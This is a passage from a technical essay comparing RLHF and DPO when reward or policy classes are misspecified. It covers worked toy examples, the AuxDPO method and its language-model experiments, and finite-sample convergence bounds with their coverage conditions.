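With many parameters, the slope g(y) becomes a vector, and its variance becomes the Fisher information matrix F. The common solution is

θ = θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · (gradient of the average reward),

where θ₀ holds the reference policy's parameters. This is a step of natural gradient ascent, a standard method in reinforcement learning that measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes and not by how much its parameters change. Gopalan and colleagues derive the formula for RLHF. They also prove, in Proposition 7, that the linearized implicit reward is the smallest of all the rewards that would lead RLHF to the same policy, with size weighted by the reference probabilities. That is another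 way of describing a least-squares projection.

The derivation requires a large beta. In their conference slides, Gopalan and colleagues describe a large beta as stretching the surface of implicit rewards until it is flat near the reference policy. A result in the appendix of Shi and colleagues shows what changes further away. At any policy, the gradient of the regularized value equals the gradient of

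−(1/(4β)) × the average squared error in reward gaps,

for pairs drawn from the current policy, with those pairs held fixed while taking the gradient. RLHF is therefore always fitting rewards on its own responses, and as it moves away from the reference policy, the relevant pairs change with it. A fixed dataset can match the relevant pairs only at the start.

DPO gives −0.43 rather than −0.5 because its loss is logistic, not squared error. When reward gaps are small, the logistic loss is nearly proportional to the squared error. If the rewards in the example were a tenth as large, DPO would give −0.0499 and RLHF −0.05. When gaps are large, the logistic loss gives less weight to errors in their size, because the preference is already close to certain.

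So for moderate reward gaps and a large beta, the reversal requires a pair distribution that is skewed relative to the one the reference policy would produce. Comparing all pairs equally is safe in the example only because the reference policy is uniform. Suppose instead that the reference policy has t = 2, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. B is now so rare that the quickest way to raise the average reward is to move probability from C to A. For large beta, RLHF therefore increases t, by about 0.44/beta. If pairs come from this reference policy, 87% of the comparisons between different responses are A–C, the kind that caused the reversal before, and DPO increases t by about 0.43/beta. If people compare all pairs equally, there are too few A–C comparisons and DPO decreases t by about 0.43/beta. At beta 1, this lowers the average reward from 0.899 to 0.869.

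Very large reward gaps can make DPO move the policy in the opposite direction from RLHF, even when people compare all pairs equally often. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 10, the reference policy is uniform, and the policy class is proportional to (e^t, e^(−1.2t), e^(0.2t)). For large β, RLHF gives βt = 0.32, while DPO gives βt = −0.11 and so lowers the average reward. Changing the last reward from 10 to 5 would barely change the labels, but it would change the RLHF solution a great deal. This case requires people to agree almost unanimously on two of the three pairs, so a skewed pair distribution seems the more common danger.

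Curated datasets may well be skewed in this sense. Many contain one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt, often from other models. Their builders may also remove pairs that are hard to judge. Nothing in this process makes the pair distribution match the reference policy's. For example, if the responses came from a weaker model that seldom writes the best kind of answer, most comparisons would be between mediocre and bad answers, as in the ten-to-one dataset. The three-response example cannot show whether real datasets are skewed enough to reverse a language model's preferences.

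The failures are also hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data, as Gopalan (2025) warns in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on this work. The full paper makes the stronger claim that the learner cannot control the proportions of different pairs. That is true of a ready-made dataset, but a developer who collects new comparisons can draw both responses from the reference policy, as the textbook version of DPO assumes, without knowing the true reward.

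### AuxDPO

For developers who cannot choose their pairs, Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss called AuxDPO. It gives each response an extra adjustable number, an auxiliary variable δ(y), and adds it to the implicit reward:

fitted reward = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + δ(x, y).

The training procedure adjusts the policy and the auxiliary variables together, and afterwards the developer discards the auxiliary variables and keeps the policy.

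Without a constraint, the auxiliary variables δ could explain every label, and training would not need to change the policy. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of δ that would not change the policy RLHF learns. Near the reference policy, that policy depends on the reward only through its covariance with the slopes g(y), so δ must have zero covariance with every slope. In matrix terms, δ must lie in the null space of the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities, each scaled by the reference probability of that response.

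In the example with rewards 1, 2 and 0, the constraint requires A and B to have the same auxiliary value. Call that value c, and set C's to zero. The fitted rewards are then βt + c for A, −βt + c for B and 0 for C. They match the true rewards exactly when

βt + c = 1 and −βt + c = 2,

so c = 1.5 and βt = −0.5. This is RLHF's answer for large beta. Because the fit is now perfect on every pair, the relative number of comparisons no longer matters. In a small test with 50 A–C comparisons and 5 of each other pair, Gopalan and colleagues report an average reward of 1.199 for AuxDPO, compared with 0.895 for DPO.

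Proposition 9 generalizes this. With unlimited comparisons and a large enough beta, AuxDPO's policy is RLHF's policy up to a small error. When beta is only 1, the example still gives −0.5 for AuxDPO, while RLHF's exact answer is −1.00, so AuxDPO reaches a regularized value of 1.121 and RLHF reaches 1.154. Even unlimited comparisons must connect all the responses. If people compare only A with C, the only equation is βt + c = 1, which has infinitely many solutions and does not determine t.

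For a real dataset of n comparisons, AuxDPO uses 2n auxiliary variables, one for each response. It replaces the exact constraint with a penalty term,

λ · ‖average over the dataset's responses of δ(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y|x)‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average estimates the right quantity if the responses come from the reference policy. If they come from elsewhere, the penalty enforces a somewhat different constraint, so AuxDPO does not entirely escape the dependence on how someone built the dataset.

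With large models, enforcing AuxDPO's constraint exactly would usually reduce it to DPO. The gradient for each response has one entry per trainable parameter, or about 8 billion for the largest model in the experiments. The main training dataset, UltraFeedback, has about 340,000 comparisons and so at most 680,000 responses. With far more parameters than responses, the gradients will usually be linearly independent, so the constraint holds exactly only when every auxiliary variable is zero. The implementation avoids this by applying the penalty separately to each small batch and adding another term that keeps the auxiliary variables away from zero.

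Linear independence also means that, to first order, the policy could match any set of rewards on the responses in the dataset. Misspecification therefore need not stop DPO from fitting the training labels, even though the policy class may still be too small to represent the true reward on all possible responses, which is the situation the theorems describe. So if AuxDPO improves a large model, the improvement could have another cause. For example, the auxiliary variables might reduce overfitting by absorbing some of the label noise.

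### The language-model experiments

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, and compared it with DPO and two DPO variants, IPO and DPOP. IPO uses a squared loss, and DPOP adds a penalty to keep the probability of winning responses from falling.

The researchers used two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with better and worse responses, covering areas such as factual accuracy and following precise instructions. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The researchers turned these questions into comparisons by pairing the correct answer with an incorrect one. For the in-domain runs, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. For the out-of-domain runs, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the benchmark.

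Accuracy here is how often the model scores the better response above the worse one. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model:

| Model | Benchmark | In-domain: DPO | In-domain: AuxDPO | Out-of-domain: DPO | Out-of-domain: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
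| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, with its largest leads on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback. But IPO beat AuxDPO on the out-of-domain MMLU-Pro test with Llama 3.2 1B, improving by 14.6% compared with 12.5%.

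These figures measure whether a model ranks two given responses correctly, whereas the propositions concern the average reward of the responses it would write. A second test comes closer to that, because it checks the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generates to MMLU-Pro questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly. After in-domain training, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO reached only 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%.

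In the UltraFeedback run, the DPO-trained model scored lower than the starting model in several subjects, including law, where accuracy fell from 27.3% to 23.6%. These drops are weak evidence for the mechanism that lowered average reward in the three-response example, despite the resemblance. The model was trained on general chat comparisons but tested on academic questions, and training on one kind of task can harm performance on another for many reasons.

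An experiment that varied the number of trainable parameters is more relevant to misspecification, because freezing part of a network shrinks its policy class. According to the theory, AuxDPO's lead over DPO should then grow. Gopalan and colleagues trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the network's layers. For the in-domain tests on the two smaller models, they also trained only the last layer, or only a small set of added weights within it. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in these two most restricted settings. This fits the theory, although a smaller class also changes how much a model overfits.

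However, AuxDPO needs more memory than DPO because it uses the gradient of the reference policy's log-probability for every response. When training the 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, it reserved 81 GiB on most of them, compared with 26 GiB for DPO. This gives up some of the efficiency that makes DPO attractive.

These language-model runs show that AuxDPO can improve on DPO. None of them includes two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO achieves its purpose of finding policies closer to the ones RLHF would have found. Shi and colleagues did run RLHF with a restricted policy, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model with the first half of its layers frozen. RLHF outperformed online DPO, which labels fresh responses during training. But they gave RLHF the model that defined the true reward, so that run tests only the second stage, policy optimization.

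## What does RLHF lose when the reward class is too small, and what if both classes are?

DPO has the advantage when the reward class lacks the true reward but the policy class contains the optimal policy. With unlimited comparisons that connect all the responses, DPO then returns the optimal policy, while RLHF optimizes a wrong reward and usually returns a worse policy. If both classes are misspecified, either method can perform better, and which one does can depend on which pairs people compared.

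### A reward model that cannot separate two responses

Suppose A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, but the reward model must give A and B the same score, perhaps because they differ only in a detail that its features do not capture. The reward class then contains only rewards of the form (s, s, 0). The policy can be any distribution, the reference policy is uniform and beta is 1.

People prefer A to C 88.1% of the time and B to C 73.1% of the time. The reward model has to predict the same probability for both pairs, so if people compare all three pairs equally often, the likelihood is highest at the average, 80.6%. That gives s = log(0.806/0.194) = 1.42. The comparisons of A with B don't affect s, because the fitted gap between them is zero for every s.

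| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RLHF | 0.446, 0.446, 0.107 | 1.339 | 1.200 |
| DPO (optimal) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 1.309 |

RLHF loses 0.109 of regularized value and DPO loses nothing. Nearly all of RLHF's loss comes from having to give A and B the same score. The best shared score is 1.5, the average of the two true rewards, and it still loses 0.1087, compared with 0.1090 for the fitted score. Changing the pair distribution moves the fitted score s between 1 and 2, but the loss never exceeds 0.124.

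Other reward classes make RLHF far more sensitive to the pair distribution. In the earlier example with rewards 1, 2 and 0, DPO ended up below the reference policy because its implicit rewards were restricted to the form (t, −t, 0) and A–C comparisons were ten times as common as those of either other pair. If the reward model has that restriction instead and the policy has none, then at beta 1 RLHF returns the same bad policy that DPO did, with a regularized value of 0.844, while DPO reaches the optimum of 1.309. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) likewise gives a two-point example in which RLHF lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers, even though the reward looks predictive in training.

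Shi and colleagues prove in Proposition 5 that RLHF can at best tie with DPO in this setting, because DPO returns π_opt and no policy has a higher regularized value. To show that RLHF can do strictly worse, they reuse the example from Proposition 3 in which A and B are equally good and DPO returns the reference policy. This time they restrict the reward model, which must score C exactly halfway between A and B. With balanced comparisons, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy while DPO returns π_opt.

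If the policy class is unrestricted, any error in a reward gap leaves RLHF with some loss, because only π_opt has zero loss and only the true reward, up to a constant, leads to π_opt. With a restricted policy class, RLHF can sometimes find the best policy in the class even with a wrong reward. For instance, if the class contains only π_opt and one much worse policy, even a crude reward may be enough for RLHF to choose π_opt.

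### How the loss depends on beta

The fitted score of 1.42 does not depend on beta, but the loss does. As beta approaches zero, the optimal policy always answers A and earns 2, while the RLHF policy divides its answers evenly between A and B and earns 1.5. A weaker penalty raises the average reward of both policies, but it raises the optimal policy's more.

The value-loss identity gives the exact cost for an unrestricted policy. Let e(y) be the fitted reward minus the true reward, and let ē be its average over RLHF's responses. Substituting the two policies into β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) gives

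loss = β · log(average over RLHF's responses of exp(−(e(y) − ē)/β)).

When the errors are small compared with β, this is approximately Var(e)/(2β). A constant error has no variance, so it causes no loss.

Now suppose that, after subtracting a suitable constant, every error lies between −ε and ε. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, then limits the loss to ε²/(2β). The loss also cannot exceed 2ε, the largest possible error in a reward gap, which is essentially a bound that Shi and colleagues derive in their appendix. In the example the fitted reward has ε = 0.5:

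| Beta | RLHF's loss | ε²/(2β) | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.0125 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.431 | 1.25 | 1 |

The quadratic bound is tighter whenever ε is below 4β, so under a strong penalty, halving the reward error cuts the bound on RLHF's loss to a quarter.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same quadratic dependence in a different setting. The learner picks its own responses over T rounds and observes a noisy numerical reward for each. If the best reward function in its class is within ζ of the true reward everywhere, misspecification adds a term of order Tζ²/β to the upper bound on total regularized value lost, or ζ²/β per round. The algorithm must be given ζ in advance. The paper leaves learning from preferences to future work, so its theorem does not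 cover RLHF as defined here.

These bounds also require a limit on the error at every possible response, and a language model has an enormous number of them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens without such a limit in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high fitted reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with a KL penalty. If the error is light-tailed, optimal policies can become arbitrarily useful as the penalty is weakened. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future ones may not be.

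A common precaution is to average the scores of several reward models, which Liu and colleagues describe as a way to make the policy less sensitive to any one model's errors. Averaging helps with errors that differ between models, but it cannot help in the example above, because the average of any number of rewards of the form (s, s, 0) still gives A and B the same score.

### Does a smaller beta rescue DPO?

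Nika and colleagues published the first bounds comparing the two methods when the reward class is wrong. They consider linear rewards and loglinear policies, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features plus a normalizing term. In their bounds, ε limits the error of the best reward in the class. Leaving aside estimation error and the correction D for scoring by average reward, their Theorem 6.1 bounds RLHF's loss by 2ε. Theorem 6.2 bounds DPO's by the smaller of 2ε and a term of order

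β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt),

where π_θ is the best loglinear approximation to π_opt. They conclude that RLHF has a constant extra error, while a developer can make DPO's shrink by lowering beta as the dataset grows, provided the KL divergence stays bounded.

By the value-loss identity, β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt) is exactly the regularized value that π_θ loses, so it is the shortfall due to the policy class. If the class contains π_opt, the term is zero at any β, in agreement with Proposition 5, and there is no need to lower β. Nika and colleagues initially assume that the class contains π_opt, but this assumption is not made in the proof of Theorem 6.2.

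If the policy class does not contain π_opt, lowering beta can make the shortfall worse. For example, if the rewards are again 2, 1 and 0 but every policy in the class must give A and B equal probability, the best policy in the class has a KL divergence from π_opt of 0.109 at beta 1, 4.31 at beta 0.1 and 49.3 at beta 0.01. Multiplied by beta, these become 0.109, 0.431 and 0.493, which approach 0.5 rather than zero. The KL divergence grows because π_opt concentrates on A as beta falls, while every policy in the class must still give B as much probability as A.

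The assumption of a bounded KL divergence also conflicts with the policy class that Nika and colleagues define. They limit the length of the parameter vector to B, so every response has a probability of at least e^(−2B)/Y, where Y is the number of possible responses. As beta approaches zero, β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt) approaches the shortfall in average reward, which is at least e^(−2B)/Y times the reward gap between the best and worst responses. The order notation in Theorem 6.2 omits a factor of Y · e^(2B), which cancels the e^(−2B)/Y. With B fixed, the full term in this limit is therefore at least as large as the reward gap, and no policy's average reward can fall short by more than that. Only the 2ε alternative remains informative, and RLHF has that bound too.

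The 2ε bound can fail because its ε measures the error of the best reward in the class, while maximum likelihood finds the reward that best fits the compared pairs. The proof of Theorem 6.1 treats these two rewards as the same in the limit. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, and the class contains rewards of the form (w, w/4, 0), with w between 0 and 1. At w = 0.8 the largest error is 0.2, so the theorem bounds the loss at 0.4 with unlimited data. But if people compare only B with C, their choices split evenly and the fitted w is 0. RLHF then stays at the uniform reference policy, and at beta 0.1 it loses 0.557. The loss is still about 0.53 if one comparison in a thousand is between A and C. The bound derived from Hoeffding's lemma avoids this problem because its ε measures the error of the fitted reward.

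The proof for DPO has a similar weakness. It assumes that DPO converges to the best policy in the class, but under misspecification, DPO converges to a policy that depends on the pair distribution.

Even two correct upper bounds would not show which method does better, since a method can do much better than its bound. Suppose the true rewards for answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the reward class requires A's reward to be three times B's, with C's fixed at zero. The closest reward in the class has a largest error ε of 0.25, so the 2ε bound allows a loss of 0.5. If all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted rewards are about (1.92, 0.64, 0). At beta 0.1, RLHF then almost always chooses A, the best answer, and its loss is below 0.00001. Proving that misspecification must hurt RLHF requires a lower bound or an explicit example, which Proposition 5 provides.

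### When both classes are wrong

The two methods still tie if the misspecified classes are equal. If they differ, there is no general ranking. Combine the two restrictions used so far: the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the reward model must score A and B alike, and the policy must have probabilities proportional to (e^t, e^(−t), 1). With beta at 1, the regularized values are:

| Comparisons | RLHF | DPO |
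|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 1.000 | 1.109 |
| B–C ten times as often as each other pair | 1.000 | 0.844 |

RLHF's fitted reward does not favor A over B, and the policy class leaves little else to adjust, so RLHF stays at the reference policy in both cases. DPO can learn that A is better, and with balanced comparisons it does, so it outperforms RLHF. With the skewed dataset, DPO moves towards B, as in the earlier reversal, and does worse than RLHF.

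At beta 0.1, however, RLHF's second stage has two equally good solutions under the fitted reward. One almost always answers A and has a true regularized value of 1.89. The other almost always answers B and has a true regularized value of 0.89, which is lower than the reference policy's.

Neither class in this example contains the other. Shi and colleagues exclude such partial overlaps and study nested classes, where either method can still win. Their four examples again use true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Two keep the policy class with probabilities proportional to (e^t, e^(−t), 1), and two change it.

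Proposition 8 covers a reward class that is smaller than the implicit reward class. DPO wins in the example from Proposition 5 when π_opt is removed from the otherwise unrestricted policy class. RLHF still returns the reference policy, while DPO can get arbitrarily close to π_opt. RLHF wins in an example where the reward class contains only the function (0.1, −0.1, 0) and beta is 0.1. RLHF returns (0.665, 0.090, 0.245), which has value 0.729, while DPO stays at the reference policy, which has value 0.667.

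In the opposite case, Proposition 9, the reward class contains every implicit reward and one more function, (2, 2, 0). It exaggerates the true gaps but fits the comparisons best, so RLHF selects it. When beta is small, RLHF then almost always gives one of the two good answers and beats DPO, which again stays at the reference policy. To make DPO win, Shi and colleagues restrict the policy class to t of at least 10. DPO then selects t = 10, and RLHF selects t of about 20. DPO's regularized value is higher by only about 0.0000045 when beta is 0.1, because both policies answer A nearly every time. The example proves that a richer reward class does not guarantee a win for RLHF, but it gives no reason to expect a noticeable loss.

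### Does the better reward give the better policy?

Shi and colleagues draw a general principle from these results: "Better reward learning yields higher expected value." They argue that RLHF returns the best policy in the class for its fitted reward, and DPO returns the best one for its implicit reward. With exact optimization, the two policies can then differ only if the rewards differ, apart from ties.

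That much follows from the theorems, but a reward that fits people's preferences better does not always give a better policy, as two of the paper's examples show. In the second half of Proposition 8, RLHF's reward scores B below C, although B is better. This reward fits the comparisons slightly worse than DPO's constant implicit reward (average log loss of 0.696 versus 0.693), yet RLHF's policy is better. In the second half of Proposition 9, RLHF's reward fits far better than DPO's (0.674 versus 0.918), yet its policy is very slightly worse.

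The same can happen when the policy is unrestricted. Suppose the true rewards for responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and compare two misspecified reward classes. One is the class that gives A and B the same score. The other allows any scores between 0 and 0.6, and its best fit is (0.6, 0.3, 0), which ranks the responses correctly but makes the gaps between them much too small.

| Fitted reward | Log loss | Value lost at beta 1 | Value lost at beta 0.1 |
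|---|---|---|---|
| (1.42, 1.42, 0) | 0.559 | 0.109 | 0.431 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0) | 0.593 | 0.141 | 0.031 |

The tied reward fits the comparisons better and gives the better policy at beta 1. At beta 0.1, the compressed reward gives a far better policy, because a weak penalty turns small reward gaps into strong preferences, while no penalty weight can break the tie between A and B. So which reward model is better can depend on the beta a developer uses, even with the same data.

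The principle holds only if a reward's quality means its accuracy on the policy's own responses, which matters for regularized value, rather than its fit to the dataset. A perfect fit achieves both goals, but when the reward class is misspecified, we have to choose between them.

The change in responses during training matters for the same reason. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a reward model can have low error on its data and still lead to a policy with a large loss, mainly because the optimized policy produces different responses from those in the data. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees a small worst-case loss, but a misspecified class may not contain a reward model with error that low. They find similar problems when training includes the kind of regularization that RLHF uses. Accuracy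 on held-out comparisons therefore does not reliably predict whether an explicit or an implicit reward will give the better policy, especially if those comparisons come from the same source as the training data.

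## How does the error of each method shrink with more comparisons?

When the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, both methods approach the optimal policy as the number of comparisons, n, grows. For a fixed beta, and with comparisons that cover the responses well, each method's loss in regularized value shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The first published comparison gave RLHF a slower rate than DPO only because of how the rates were proved. The methods' errors can differ when one method has to estimate more parameters than the other.

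### The first finite-sample comparison

Nika and colleagues work with linear rewards and loglinear policies. The reward has d_R features and the policy has d_P. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy is also loglinear, and the policy features can express every reward in the reward class, so both classes contain their targets. With exact optimization, Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 give each method's shortfall in average reward. Leaving out coverage constants and logarithms, the shortfalls are of order

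RLHF: √(d_R/n) + D
DPO: d_P/(βn) + D.

D is the earlier correction for scoring policies by average reward. It is at most βK, where K is the KL divergence of the policy with the highest average reward from the reference policy.

With all constants set to 1 and beta at 0.1, the terms that depend on n are:

| d_R | d_P | n | RLHF: √(d_R/n) | DPO: d_P/(βn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.1 |
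| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.316 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

When both dimensions equal d, the two terms cross at n = d/β², which is 10,000 here. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO seems to do better when n is much larger than d, and that RLHF does better when n is below d, which they say is the usual case for language models. But when n is below d and β is at most 1, both terms exceed 1. Since no policy's average reward can fall short by more than 1, neither of the bounds being compared limits the error in that range.

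The DPO term can be made small by raising beta, but this raises the limit on D. If K is 1, the two together are at most

β + d_P/(βn),

which is smallest at β = √(d_P/n), where it equals 2√(d_P/n). In the last row of the table, that means lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01, which cuts the sum from 0.101 to 0.02. With beta tuned in this way, DPO's bound shrinks as 1/√n, like RLHF's, and the remaining difference is between d_P and d_R. Nika and colleagues add that RLHF can set beta to 0 and remove D altogether, whereas DPO's bound grows without limit as beta falls.

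Replacing exact optimization with gradient descent adds an error of order (1 − 1/n)^t for the reward model and (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t for DPO after t steps. At β = 0.1, DPO's bound therefore takes about ten times as many steps as the reward model's to shrink by the same factor.

### What the coverage constants measure

A comparison provides information about the reward only along the difference between the two responses' features. Nika and colleagues summarize these differences in a matrix, the average over the dataset of each difference vector times its own transpose. Its smallest eigenvalue shows how much the pairs vary in the direction where they vary least. RLHF's coverage constant is

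Λ_R = 1/√(smallest eigenvalue + λ),

where λ is a small positive number that keeps the constant finite. It multiplies √(d_R/n) in the bound. DPO has a matching constant, Λ_P, computed from the policy features.

Suppose a reward has two features, accuracy and politeness, and each pair of responses differs by 1 in exactly one of them. If half the pairs differ in accuracy, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5 and Λ_R is 1.4. If only one pair in a hundred does, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01 and Λ_R is 10. The second dataset needs 50 times as many comparisons to reach the same bound, because so few of them show how much people value accuracy.

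Theorem 4.2 multiplies DPO's term by Λ_P, but its proof uses the norm of the inverse matrix, which is Λ_P². The coverage constants also hide some dependence on the dimension d. Nika and colleagues limit every feature vector to length at most 1, so the eigenvalues add up to at most 4 and the smallest is at most 4/d. With 100 features and a negligible λ, the coverage constant is therefore at least 5. Setting it to 1 shows how the formulas behave but does not predict any actual loss.

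RLHF's bound also includes a factor that reflects how informative the labels are. If the reward weights can have length up to F, this factor is 2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F), which is 9.5 at F = 1 and 57 at F = 2. It grows because the exact size of a large reward gap is hard to estimate from labels.

### One policy with two rates

The two rates cannot both be right when the reward and the policy use the same features. If ψ is the shared feature vector and the reference policy has weights θ₀, a policy with weights θ has implicit reward

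β(θ − θ₀) · ψ(x, y),

plus a prompt-only term. DPO and the reward model are then running the same logistic regression. If the reward model's fitted weights are ω, RLHF returns the policy with weights θ₀ + ω/β, and so does DPO. This is the shared-feature case of the equivalence theorem, in which neither method needs more comparisons than the other. The only exception comes from the limits that Nika and colleagues place on the size of rewards and weights, and these stop mattering with enough data if the true values lie well inside them.

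Yet with 100 features, a million comparisons and beta at 0.1, the theorems give the same policy a loss of order 0.01 when RLHF produces it and 0.001 when DPO does. D does not explain the difference, since it is the same for both.

The slower rate comes from a loose step in the RLHF proof. Leaving aside a term for the sampling of prompts, the proof bounds the loss of regularized value by

Σ (π_opt(y) − π_RLHF(y)) · (r(y) − r̂(y)),

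where r̂ is the fitted reward. The reward error shrinks as 1/√n. The proof treats the difference between the policies as a constant, but it shrinks as 1/√n too, because similar rewards lead to similar policies. The product therefore shrinks as 1/n. The DPO proof keeps the squared error and so obtains the faster rate.

Nika and colleagues support the slower rate with a lower bound from a 2023 paper by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. That bound concerns plain average reward, so it does not show that regularized value converges slowly. It also applies to every method, including DPO. To use it, they assume that the reference policy is already the best policy. Under that assumption, a learner could return the reference policy and lose nothing.

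The two-response example with rewards 1 and 0 shows both rates at once. At beta 1 with a uniform reference policy, RLHF and DPO both fit a single reward gap, whose true value is 1. The approximate errors are:

| Comparisons | Typical error in the reward gap | Typical error in average reward | Expected loss of regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.0044 | 0.00005 |

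With 100 times as many comparisons, the first two errors shrink by a factor of 10 and the loss of regularized value shrinks by a factor of 100. Regularized value is at its maximum at the optimal policy, so a small step away in either direction reduces it very little. Average reward is not at its maximum there, so it changes in proportion to the error. Overestimating the gap raises it above the optimal policy's 0.731, and underestimating the gap lowers it.

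DPO's apparent need for more gradient steps also disappears with shared features. With the step size Nika and colleagues use for DPO, which is proportional to 1/β², gradient descent on the policy weights follows the same path as gradient descent on the reward weights, up to a constant in the step size. Setting β to 0 has no advantage in this model either, because the two methods return the same policy at every positive β, however small.

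### Sharper rates for regularized value

The 1/n rate also holds with more than two responses. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that the loss in regularized value is at most 1/β times the squared reward error, averaged over responses from a policy between the optimal one and the fitted one. Earlier analyses used techniques from problems without a KL penalty, in which the loss is proportional to the error itself.

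Bringing the loss down to ε takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons under the older analyses and d/(βε) under the sharper one. With 100 parameters, a β of 0.1, a target loss of 0.001 and constants again set to 1, the requirement falls from 100 million comparisons to 1 million.

The same paper proves a lower bound for learning from preferences. For any algorithm, there are problems in which it needs at least the smaller of these two numbers, up to constants. No method can therefore guarantee a loss of smaller order than

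the smaller of √(d/n) and d/(βn).

These two terms, which Nika and colleagues assigned to RLHF and DPO, are better understood as two stages of one curve. The curve changes from the slow rate to the fast one at about n = d/β².

The algorithm that Zhao, Ye and colleagues use to reach the fast rate collects comparisons twice, first from the reference policy and then from an intermediate policy. Ordinary two-stage RLHF has only the original dataset. Cho and Sun (2026) bound the loss of regularized value for that case in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*. They add noise while training a linear reward model, so that the model reveals little about any individual's data, and then optimize the policy against it. Their bound has one term for the noise and another, of order d_R/(βn) up to logarithms, for the limited number of comparisons. The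 second term has the same form as DPO's term in Nika and colleagues' theorem, with d_R in place of d_P.

A direct calculation gives the constant in a favorable case. Suppose that reward gaps are small, also relative to beta, and that both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy. The fitted reward then has an expected error variance of about 2d/n. The earlier approximation for the loss, Var(e)/(2β), turns this into

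d/(βn).

The coverage constants have dropped out, because the comparisons vary most in the same directions as the policy's own responses.

### How much coverage the fast rate needs

Other datasets are less favorable. Cho and Sun assume that no policy under consideration gives any response more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability. This is a strong assumption because it applies even to policies nobody would want to use.

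*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) weakens the coverage condition with a method called pessimism. The algorithm fits a reward, subtracts more from it for responses that the data cover less well, and optimizes the policy against the result. Because the adjusted reward is unlikely to overestimate any response, the data only need to cover the responses the optimal policy would produce. The main theorem assumes numerical ratings, and an extension to pairwise comparisons reaches a similar rate. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the same weaker condition and notes that it typically gives a much smaller coverage constant.

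Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Let C be the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that in some problems every algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to C/(βε). With rewards between 0 and 1, C can be as large as e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1, but their lower bound at that β only covers C up to about 12. In their simulations with two responses, the loss shrank at close to the predicted 1/n rate for each reference policy tested, and at the same sample size the loss was larger when coverage was worse.

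Methods that skip the reward model can also have error that grows with coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for every method that uses only comparisons of responses from the starting policy, including DPO. Once n is large enough, the worst-case error is at least of order coverage/n. The paper measures error by KL(π_opt ‖ π), but the loss in regularized value depends on KL(π ‖ π_opt), so the bound does not translate directly into lost value.

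### Reward parameters and policy parameters

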